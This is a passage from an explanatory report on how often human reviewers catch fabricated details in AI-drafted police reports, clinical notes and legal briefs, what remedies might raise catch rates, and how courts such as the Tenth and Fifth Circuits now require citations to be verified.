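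Reviewers who miss errors also overestimate how reliable the tool is. Suppose 20 out of 100 drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 30% of them. The reviewer notices 6 faulty drafts and concludes that the tool is right 94% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If that impression leads to less checking, the reviewer will notice even fewer errors and trust the tool still more. The Romanian survey fits this pattern, since people with more trust checked less, but it recorded attitudes only once, so it can't show trust and checking changing over time.

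People rely less on an AI tool when it makes more errors they can see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten diagrams from an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively.

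The bids fell by only 6 cents from best to worst, though. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents. The bids needn't match those values exactly, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions. The researchers also revealed every failure in the demonstration, whereas a reviewer in an office learns only about the failures that somebody notices.

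Rare fabrications are harder to catch, even for a reviewer who stays alert. Airport baggage screeners and others who search for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare. At the hallucination rate of 1.47% that *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) also cites, a clinician would read about 68 sentences for each false one. The doctors in Biro's experiment saw a faulty reply every four or five messages, so they probably had more reason to expect errors than they would with a good drafting tool. There appear to be no experiments that vary how often a document contains a fabrication, which would show how much this matters.

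Better models could therefore make each remaining fabrication more dangerous. If a new tool halves the number of fabrications but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 30% to 10%, the number that survive review drops from 70% to 45% of the original total. This is a reduction of about 36%, rather than 50%.

### Polished writing and convincing reasons

Readers may question text less when it reads well. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked researchers to edit abstracts of scientific papers, some written by people and others by AI, for submission to an imaginary conference. When the researchers didn't know the source, they made fewer changes to the AI-generated abstracts, which they found more readable.

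When the editors were told the source of each abstract, they edited the AI-generated and human-written ones by similar amounts, mainly because they changed the human-written ones less. Disclosure only slightly affected how much they changed the AI-generated ones, so labeling a draft as AI-written doesn't necessarily lead to closer reading.

This experiment measured edits to style and wording, so it can't show that fluent text hides factual errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent AI text strengthens automation bias, but found no studies that tested this directly. AI text also isn't always easier to read. In the police trial, AI-assisted reports had longer words and were less readable, and supervisors' ratings didn't correlate with how complex the writing was.

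Convincing but wrong explanations could do more damage than well-written prose, since they give a reviewer a reason to stop checking. Beck and colleagues cite 2024 research by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. The equivalent in a policy paper might be a correct figure followed by an invented explanation of its cause. A reviewer who confirms the figure could easily accept the explanation too.

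Citations also raise readers' trust, even when they are worthless. A reviewer who sees a complete-looking reference may assume that someone has already opened the source.

### The work of checking, and having nothing to check against

Suppose a report has 200 claims with sources, 4 of them fabricated, and it takes three minutes to open a source and find the relevant passage. Checking everything takes ten hours and turns up one fabrication every two and a half hours on average. The other 196 checks only confirm that the text was right, and few people under a deadline check every claim before signing off a report.

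Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues were put off by a small amount of extra work on a single figure, and correcting a fabricated source takes far more. The reviewer may have to search for a real study, discover that none exists, and rewrite the argument that depended on the fabricated one. Time pressure adds to the problem. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

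Some claims have no source document for a reviewer to open. The person who saw the patient or made the arrest can check a draft against memory, at least for a few hours. A supervisor who wasn't there can judge only whether the report is clear, consistent and believable, and details fabricated by a language model usually are all three. To check them, the supervisor has to play the recording or ask the officer.

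Even with the source to hand, reviewers may need to read differently to find omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* suggests that clinicians are less likely to notice information omitted without any indication than information that is visibly wrong.

Biro's results don't support that suggestion, because the doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. But four errors and 20 doctors are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The omissions were also failures to respond to alarming symptoms in the patient's message, which a doctor would know to look for. A reviewer has no similar cue to look for a missing detail that was mentioned halfway through an hour-long recording.

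### When reviewers do better, or distrust too much

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used participants from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the result and earned more by working faster. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

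This is a good reason to be cautious about applying Beck and colleagues' results to professionals, but it doesn't explain the other findings. Biro's participants were practising doctors answering the kind of message they answer at work, and Dratsch's were radiologists reading mammograms. Both groups let most of the errors through, and even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

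Clinicians did better in a study of computer-read heart traces. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, reports that they accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which implies that they overruled the computer in most of the others. One possible reason is that reading a heart trace is a routine skill, the trace itself gives a definite answer, and doctors have long known that computers misread them. Even so, 10% of the cases ended in unnecessary treatment.

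Reviewers can also trust AI text too little. Hazra and colleagues cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which people judged identical passages from German theses more favourably when they were labelled as human-written, even if the label was false. Other researchers have found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it performs better than humans overall. Most of the Romanian staff, however, had seen a serious error and kept using the tools every week.

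Reviewers can also distrust a draft too much. A reviewer who changes a correct figure introduces an error, and one who discards the draft loses any time the tool saved. Beck and colleagues therefore measured unnecessary corrections as well as missed ones.

Low use of a tool doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so this figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Biro's study, in which 95% of doctors called the drafts helpful. Changing the model's instructions also raised use from 12% to 20%, so the staff seem to have responded to the quality or relevance of the drafts.

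### What a low catch rate leaves in the document

Suppose a report contains 4 fabrications and one reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each. On average the reviewer finds 1.2 and leaves 2.8. The chance of finding all four is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081,

or less than 1%. The chance of finding none at all is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so in about a quarter of such reports the reviewer would come away thinking the draft was clean.

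That assumes the reviewer reads everything. If a reviewer checks only 70% of drafts line by line, as the Romanian staff reported, and catches nothing in the rest, the overall catch rate drops to 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and the average number of fabrications left in each report rises to about 3.2.

Adding a second reviewer helps if that person's mistakes are independent of the first one's. Each fabrication then has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of getting past both, which leaves 1.96 on average. In general, *k* independent reviewers with catch rate *c* leave

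*n* × (1 − *c*)^*k*

of the *n* original fabrications.

Some real fabrications are easier to spot than others. If two of the four are easy, with a 55% chance of detection, and two are hard, with a 5% chance, the average catch rate is still 30%, and one reviewer still misses an average of 2.8. The table shows how much less extra reviewers help in this case, even though they work separately.

| Reviewers | Left, if all four are equally hard | Chance of finding all four | Left, if two are easy and two are hard | Chance of finding all four |
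|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.8% | 2.80 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 6.8% | 2.21 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 19% | 1.90 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 0.33 | 71% | 1.40 | 9.0% |

If all the fabrications were equally hard to catch, seven reviewers would find more than 90% of them. If some were easy to catch and others hard, the seven would find nearly all the easy ones but still miss an average of 1.4 fabrications, almost all of them hard. If two reviewers missed exactly the same fabrications, the second would catch nothing new, and an average of 2.8 would remain.

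Two people who review the same fluent AI draft are likely to miss some of the same errors, because both start from the same wrong answers. Beck and colleagues cite an older study of text labelling in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked from scratch, whose errors were more random. The second reviewer may also check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has already signed the draft.

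An invented study with a real scholar's name and a plausible title is probably one of the harder fabrications to catch. A second reviewer who doesn't look it up is no better able to catch it than the first.

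## What makes human review catch more?

An invented study looks like a real one until somebody searches for it, so a good remedy has to get reviewers to look things up. Reviewers with a deadline can't look up everything. Some remedies make each look-up easier or direct reviewers to riskier claims, while others mainly stop reviewers from skipping the check altogether.

### Review as a budget of look-ups

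In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured how many errors a reviewer catches with different budgets. The reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and no people took part. It checked short AI-drafted briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, for example by swapping two digits or using another company's number. The model could check a draft only with a tool that showed one line of one company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine look-ups.

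| Look-ups allowed | Defective drafts caught, of 25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first look-up helped the most because the model tended to choose a suspicious figure. A random look-up would have found the wrong line only 15% of the time. Each look-up after the first added about 8 or 9 percentage points on average.

In a second test, the model chose how much to check. Under its instructions, a look-up took 3 minutes and a missed error lost 10 hours. Checking all nine lines then takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it nearly always checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two at close to 4.5%.

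He then told the model that 3% of the drafts contained an error, when 30% did. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. None survived when it knew the true rate. The model corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed them.

This small study tested one model whose instructions included explicit costs. People may behave differently, and they can look at the evidence and still accept a wrong answer, as the radiologists did with the mammograms. However, the hospital staff in Romania who trusted their tools more also reported checking less, so people, like the model, may check less when they expect few errors.

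### Showing the source beside each claim

If the software displays the relevant passage next to each claim, a look-up takes seconds instead of minutes. Lijo's mathematical model of checking suggests why this could matter more than a better drafting tool. Let *κ* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *c* the cost of an error that escapes, and *R* the cost of repairing one before publication, all in minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the share of drafts with an error falls below

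*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

With *κ* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, the model implies that a reviewer who knows the tool's error rate and checks for the ideal length of time will let errors through in 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%. This share is the same whether the tool makes errors in 5% of drafts or in 20%, because the reviewer checks less when the tool is better. But if showing the source cuts *κ* from 5 minutes to 2, the share falls to 0.34%.

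Real reviewers rarely know the error rate or time their checking so well. The experiment also couldn't test this prediction, because the AI reviewer caught every error whenever it checked every line.

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool that already displays sources in this way. It extracts values from scientific papers into a table. For each value, it shows how closely the wording matches the paper and can bring up the three most relevant paragraphs with the matching words in bold.

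Scientists used the tool in four projects, and it learned from their corrections. In an environmental project, the time spent checking each paper fell from 13 minutes in the first round to 3 in the last, while the share of values they edited fell from 35% to 3%. In a medical project, the time rose from 6 minutes to 9 and the share from 12% to 25%. Checking time seems to depend partly on how much there is to correct. The source display was there throughout, so the timings can't show its effect. They also don't show how many wrong values the scientists missed.

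A displayed passage can also mislead. In the care-home review, software might show a paragraph from the lighting study, with "corridor" and "lighting" in bold, beside the claim that brighter corridors halve falls. A hurried reviewer could mistake the matching words for support. The display is probably most useful when the software finds no support, provided it shows "no supporting passage" instead of the closest match.

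Putting a source passage beside each claim also does little to help reviewers catch omissions, because they see passages only for claims the document makes. Clinicians who had the source next to a summary still missed about half of the important omissions.

### Signing off each claim

Reviewers usually sign a statement that covers the whole document. According to EFF, officers at the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida who use Draft One must add a footer saying that they have reviewed the report, made any necessary edits and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The wording is the same whether the officer checked every detail or only skimmed the first paragraph.

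With claim-by-claim sign-off, the reviewer marks each claim as supported, unsupported or unchecked, and the software records which passage they opened. If the reviewer checks 160 of a report's 200 claims, anyone who later relies on the report can see which 40 they didn't check. A reviewer may also hesitate to mark a claim as supported if they haven't opened its source.

A reviewer can defeat this check by clicking "supported" 200 times without reading the source passages. Software can lock the button until the reviewer opens each passage, but it can't make them read it. A stronger check hides the drafted figure, asks the reviewer to enter the one in the source, and compares the two.

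Extra work can also make reviewers catch fewer errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on emissions figures, people accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged. It would therefore make sense to let reviewers reject a claim with one click and leave the correction to someone else, so that rejecting a claim takes no more work than accepting it.

Itemised sign-off could also let a reviewer's doubts affect approval. The police supervisors who rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate approved them just as often as other reports. Adams et al. suggest retraining supervisors on what quality means in a document that non-specialists will read. A form that blocked approval until the officer had answered each doubt would address the problem more directly, although supervisors might then record fewer doubts.

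Checking every claim in a long report takes hours, so few organisations will require it. They could require checks only for the claims where a fabrication does the most harm, such as quotations, figures and accounts of what somebody did.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can choose where the reviewer looks by highlighting the claims that an automated checker doubts. The danger is that the reviewer reads only those. If the checker highlights a share *c* of the fabrications, and the reviewer catches a share *h* of the highlighted ones and a share *u* of the rest, the overall catch rate is

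*c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *u*.

The table assumes that the reviewer catches 90% of highlighted fabrications. The checkers' catch rates come from the GauntletScore test and the cardiology experiment.

| Checker's catch rate | Overall, if the reviewer catches 30% of unmarked fabrications | Overall, if the reviewer skips unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 70% | 60% |
| 39% | 53% | 35% |

A reviewer who catches only 30% of fabrications unaided does better in all four cases. But a reviewer who catches 60% unaided and then starts skipping unmarked text gains nothing with the better checker and drops to 35% with the weaker one. Highlighting is therefore most likely to help careless reviewers and harm careful ones.

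The 90% may also be too optimistic, because a reviewer who has dismissed twenty false alarms will probably give the next highlight less attention.

Lijo's AI reviewer almost stopped checking when it expected errors to be rare, and an unmarked passage could lead a human reviewer to expect the same. One precaution is to highlight a few randomly chosen claims alongside those the software flags, without telling the reviewer which are which. The reviewer then has to check some claims that the software accepted, and the organisation learns how often those are wrong.

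### Writing down the facts before reading the draft

A reviewer who writes down the key facts before opening the draft has an independent record to check the draft against. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) argues that officers should give their own account before they see any video or other evidence, because later information can change what a person remembers. He adds that if the report only summarizes the recording, the case loses a second, separate piece of evidence.

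In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report on it that was either accurate or contained false details, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The false details significantly impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

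Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: having participants actively look for errors in the report, and having them watch the body-worn camera footage. They call the safeguards "largely effective" in the journal article, but describe the protection as "partial" in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). Both descriptions fit if the safeguards removed much of the harm but left some.

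The participants had read the correct facts only a day earlier, but false ones still influenced them. Knowing the facts beforehand is evidently weak protection, which is a reason to write them down, although the experiment didn't test written notes. It measured memory and opinion, so it doesn't show how many errors people would have corrected in the report. An officer who was at the scene may remember it better than someone who read a summary.

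Earlier research suggests that reviewers should also watch the footage before reading the draft. In two experiments by Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), reported in *Believing is Seeing*, people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled* explains that false reports can lead people to remember things in the footage that never happened. A reviewer who reads a false draft before watching the recording may therefore be unable to rely on their memory of the recording to correct the draft.

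An officer could spend a few minutes listing the people present, the times, what each person said and anything that nobody said aloud. The software would show the draft only after the officer had saved the list. The officer or a program could then check each item against the draft to find omissions. Fox and colleagues improved their LLM judges' performance on omissions in a similar way.

Stanley suggests a simpler alternative, in which the officer records a spoken account and software transcribes it with light editing.

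An officer in a hurry can make the list useless by writing two vague lines. A conscientious officer who misremembers can also "correct" a draft that was right, so the recording should settle any disagreement about what people said. A supervisor who wasn't there would have to play the recording to make a list, and that may take longer than the review does now.

### Planted errors

Departments can set Draft One to insert absurd sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, to test whether officers read the drafts. CBS News' *Law enforcement department in Denver metro area begins using AI* (2025) reports that officers in Wheat Ridge, Colorado, must correct these sentences before submitting a report.

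Most departments seem not to want the feature. Stanley quotes the chief executive of Axon, the product's maker, as conceding that feedback was poor and that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Kelley (2025) reports in *AI Witness* that, in Colorado, the Frederick police use it, but those in Arvada and Westminster have switched it off. An EFF investigation republished by Techdirt found that, at least three times, a software bug let officers bypass the feature's safeguards against submitting unread reports.

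Even when it works, an absurd sentence is a weak test, because an officer can spot a flying squirrel while skimming, without comparing the draft with the recording. Kelley watched an Arvada officer use Draft One on a staged report of a stolen car. The caller had spelled out her surname as "Martines", but the draft had "Martinez", and it had "bank pen" for the vape pen she had left in the car. The officer caught both mistakes, but he had just spoken to the caller and a journalist was watching. A supervisor reading the draft would have no reason to question "Martinez". Prosecutors in King County, Washington, warned that some errors are so small that officers will miss them in review.

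Airports use a more realistic version of this test. Software adds fake guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. Because the fakes resemble real threats, a screener can't pass by looking for something silly. The fakes also mean that screeners see threats more often, which should make threats easier to catch. But catching more fake weapons doesn't prove that screeners catch more real ones, and real ones are too rare for an airport to measure this easily.

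An equivalent for documents would plant plausible errors, such as changing the fourteen falls in the care-home review to fifteen. The results could then be used to estimate how many real errors remain:

real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found.

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find 6 real errors, the documents probably contained about 10, so about 4 remain.

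Planted errors give a reliable estimate only if they are as hard to find as the real ones. Absurd sentences would make the estimate far too optimistic. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure came from another company, because the same number then appeared twice in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

If a reviewer misses a plausible planted error, it could end up in the final document, so the software has to keep a list of planted errors and remove them all before anyone files the report. An invented threat left in a police report could send someone to prison, whereas an absurd error, such as a flying squirrel, would be embarrassing. It is safer to plant realistic errors in training exercises or in copies of old reports.

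### Warnings

A general warning that AI makes mistakes is the easiest remedy to apply and probably the weakest. Lijo repeated his test with the false 3% error rate, this time telling the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer labelled the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing. Wrong figures remained in 17.5% of the briefs, compared with 22.5% without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

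People don't necessarily respond to labels either, as Hazra and colleagues found with researchers who edited AI-generated abstracts.

Removing false reassurance may work better than warning against it. Lijo cites research on AI systems that review code, in which detection recovered once the researchers removed misleading background information. An organisation could likewise delete any claim in its training materials that the drafting tool is 99% accurate, unless it has measured that figure on its own documents.

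Unlike a warning, the error-monitoring safeguard that Spearing and colleagues tested gave people a task. A reviewer told to find the three least certain claims in a report and look them up has to do something before signing, while one told only to "please review carefully" can scroll to the end without checking anything.

### Does careful review use up the time saved?

All of these remedies take time, and saving time is the main reason for using a drafting tool. In the best test of time savings in policing, run in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024, *No Man's Hand*) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time from opening each of 755 reports to submitting it for review.

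The officers with Draft One were not significantly faster. In the main analysis, they saved an estimated 30 minutes per report, but a few extremely long reports made that estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. When the longest 5% of reports were excluded, they took about 3 minutes longer than the usual 47, with a plausible range from 4 minutes saved to 10 lost. A large saving on ordinary reports is therefore unlikely, at least with the GPT-4 version tested. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

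Adams and colleagues point out that many officers already use templates, and that much of a police report consists of data entry that Draft One doesn't do. Officers also spent significant time removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding missing facts, according to Techdirt. The department stopped using the tool that year. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped it after a three-month trial, and EFF reports that reviewing drafts had used up some of the time the tool saved.

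Other departments report large time savings. Wheat Ridge claims 40% to 60%, and Axon has advertised a figure of 82% from Fort Collins, Colorado. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams calls the 82% figure "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. Many Manchester officers also believed that Draft One made them faster, although the timestamps didn't support this. Some departments may have saved time because they handled different kinds of incident or used newer versions of the tool, but they may also have saved it by checking less, which can't be determined from how long officers take to submit a report.

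AI drafts of replies to patient messages also saved little time. At NYU, the median reply took 331 seconds with an AI draft and 355 without, but NYU Stern notes that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the gain. A 2023 pilot with 162 clinicians found no change in the time they spent reading or writing messages, according to Physician's Weekly.

Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with what clinicians would write, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested a change in diet, which a doctor replaced with a question about whether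 she might be pregnant.

The researchers warn that editing such drafts may take longer than writing from scratch, but they measured the amount of editing rather than the time it took, which they plan to measure in later work. Tim Burdick, a doctor on the team, guesses that a draft is substantially helpful only if it needs less than 30% editing. Adapting the models to individual doctors' style reduced editing by 26%. But less editing helps only if the draft is correct, because doctors also leave text unedited when they miss an error in it.

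Review also limits how much time a drafting tool can save. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's version. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can be at most 3.7 times as fast (404/109), however quickly the model writes.

Lijo decides whether a time saving is worthwhile by dividing the minutes saved per document by the number of extra errors per document. The result is the most time each extra error can lose before the tool stops being worthwhile. For example, if a tool saves 18 minutes a report but lets through 3 extra errors per 100 reports, the limit is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per error.

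He applies this to an experiment with management consultants on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. The tool was worth using only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. An invented detail in a police report could easily take a defence lawyer longer than that to disprove.

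## What do courts, governments and regulators require, and does it work?

A lawyer or police officer who skips checking a draft saves time, but other people suffer much of the harm if it contains a fabrication. Courts, governments and regulators have responded with rules that require one or more of four things.

| What someone must do | Example | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
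| Disclose that they used AI | Some American judges, Canadian government tenders | Readers know which documents to check | It doesn't show which sentences are false |
| Certify that a person checked the document | A federal appeals court in Denver, from January 2027 | The signer has a list of checks to do | People can sign without checking |
| Keep the AI's first draft | California, for police reports | Investigators can see what the officer changed | It helps only if someone questions the report |
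| Answer for errors afterwards | Courts generally | Fear of punishment makes people check | Someone has to find the error first |

### Disclosing the use of AI

Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the statement. If they used AI, they must also certify that a person reviewed the AI's wording for accuracy and that every citation refers to a real authority. A litigant argued that this order violated his right to free speech, but Wang rejected this in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) agrees with her, because courts already require many other statements in briefs, such as word counts.

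Rules that require lawyers to disclose their use of AI are meant to show judges and opponents which briefs to double-check. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that such labels will soon be useless. AI is becoming part of almost all the software lawyers use, so a lawyer who follows the rule would have to label everything. A lawyer who files a brief without reading it may also neglect to label it, and nobody will know until someone finds an error.

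Other courts have decided not to require disclosure. New York's court system adopted a rule in 2026 that lets lawyers use AI without saying so but makes them fully responsible for accuracy, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers* (2026). The Illinois Supreme Court advises judges not to require disclosure, though several judges there require it anyway. One federal judge in Illinois, Sharon Coleman, prohibits using AI to "draft memoranda". A commentary in The National Law Review points out that a lawyer could still use AI for research, then write the memorandum without it and include an invented case.

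Governments have begun asking contractors to disclose their use of AI. Canada changed its tender terms after false citations were found in Deloitte's health report for Newfoundland and Labrador. iAfrica reports that bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and that the government can assess the risks at any time before or after it awards the contract.

A clause requiring a list of intended AI uses before work begins might not have prevented the errors in Deloitte's Australian report, where staff used AI for footnotes without the department's agreement. Such a list will not include shortcuts that staff take later to meet a deadline. The clause would give the government a stronger claim for a refund, but requiring a copy of every cited source with the report would probably do more to prevent false citations.

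### The Tenth Circuit's Rule 46.5

The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, hears federal appeals from six states. In November 2026 it became the first federal appeals court to require a human check of every citation. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) sets out the terms of the new Rule 46.5. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing certifies that a human has independently verified four things:

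1. The cited authorities exist.
2. The quotations and citations are accurate.
3. Each authority supports the point for which the filing cites it.
4. The filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

The third item is the most demanding because verifying it requires reading the decision. It covers errors that a search for the case name would miss.

Under the 10th Circuit's final rule, the certifications "have the same force and effect" whether or not AI helped prepare the document. Keckley (2026), in *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules*, likewise reports that all submissions need human review. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes the rule as applying to filings that use AI. That was true of the version the court proposed on 18 September, but the court widened it after public comment.

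The wider version is easier to enforce because the court doesn't have to establish who used AI, which can be difficult. The National Law Review's *HOLY SANCTIONS!* describes a Texas case from June 2026 in which a lawyer's filing cited a case that didn't exist. She said that a law clerk had written the draft and a paralegal had filed the wrong version. She couldn't say for certain whether the clerk had used AI, because the clerk had since left the firm. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, it wouldn't matter whether the clerk had used AI.

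The court also seems to have made the duty more precise. The proposal required a human to verify the accuracy of the "legal analysis", according to an article in The National Law Review (2026). Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether an analysis is accurate. They can also disagree about whether a decision supports the sentence that cites it, but that is usually a narrower question.

If a filing breaks the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike out the document, or decide the appeal against the filer. According to Henderson, it can also impose a fine or make the filer pay some of the opponent's legal fees. The court can penalize the person who signed, the party they represent, or both. A client could therefore lose a good argument because of a citation that only the lawyer could have checked. The National Law Review recommends that the court be more lenient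 with people who promptly correct an isolated mistake.

The rule gives conscientious lawyers a useful checklist, but careless lawyers can sign as easily as before because filers don't have to record who checked each citation.

### The Fifth Circuit's refusal and the Texas proposal

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had earlier proposed a similar rule. Filers would have had to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text. The court received thirteen comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. In June 2024 it dropped the proposal and published a notice reminding lawyers of their duties.

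That notice itself cited the wrong rule. It cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which covers forms for certain bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which covers lawyer discipline. The error stayed on the court's website for more than two years, and a law firm and another judge repeated it. The National Law Review (2026) found no evidence that AI was involved. The mistake supports the Tenth Circuit's decision to cover every filing, since anyone who had looked up the cited rule would have noticed the error.

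The Fifth Circuit, which considered existing rules sufficient, soon had to apply them in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements in a brief by the lawyer Heather Hersh. One of the quotations was attributed to the opposing side's brief. Hersh first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI but said it was only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges didn't believe her and ordered her to pay US$2,500 for failing to verify the brief and for being less than forthcoming.

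Hersh had written the brief to contest an earlier penalty. A lower court had ordered her firm and another of its lawyers to pay about US$33,000 for suing without properly investigating the client's claims. That order was still in force when Hersh filed her brief, but it evidently didn't make the firm check the filing. The Fifth Circuit later cancelled the order.

The ruling also undermines the court's earlier reasoning. Elrod writes that in 2024 the court thought existing rules were enough to deter misuse, but that the problem is "getting worse—not better". The rejected rule might not have worked either, because someone willing to mislead a court about using AI might also have signed a false certificate. But the certificate would have given the court a clearer breach to punish.

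The Supreme Court of Texas has given preliminary approval to amendments under which anyone signing a filing would also be stating that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Like the Tenth Circuit's rule, the amendments would apply whether or not anyone had used AI. Baker Botts notes that they don't require each authority to support the point it is cited for. They therefore wouldn't cover the most common error in the test on Colombian law. The Texas court expected the change to take effect on 1 October 2026 but had issued no final order by the start of December.

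The federal trial court for the Eastern District of Texas has also widened its rule on verifying AI material, which used to cover only people without a lawyer. The revised rule, due to take effect on 1 December 2025, covers everyone, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

### Punishment after the event

Penalties for similar errors vary widely, even within one court. On 9 February 2026 the Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer who was representing herself to pay her opponent US$1,000 for fake citations from ChatGPT, as Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports. Four days later, it only warned a lawyer who had cited an invented decision in a family's asylum appeal, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026). The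 harshest treatment of the three went to a woman without a lawyer, who arguably had the best excuse. The court dismissed her appeal in December 2025 after she filed a brief containing 11 fictitious cases.

A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay US$109,700 in penalties and costs, which KIOS describes as a possible record. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer repeatedly lied to the court about his misuse of AI. Courts often seem to punish lawyers more for lying about an error than for the error itself. They have also publicly reprimanded lawyers, suspended them and referred them to disciplinary bodies. Recorded fines total more than US$1.15 million, according to a LawDistrict analysis reported by Legal Reader.

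The Alabama judge also criticised the law firm, which paid for the AI tool and encouraged its lawyers to use it but couldn't explain how it enforced any policy on responsible use. Putting pressure on firms is sensible because a firm can buy software that checks quotations and refuse to file a brief until a second person has read the cited cases, whereas a fine on one lawyer changes only that lawyer's incentives.

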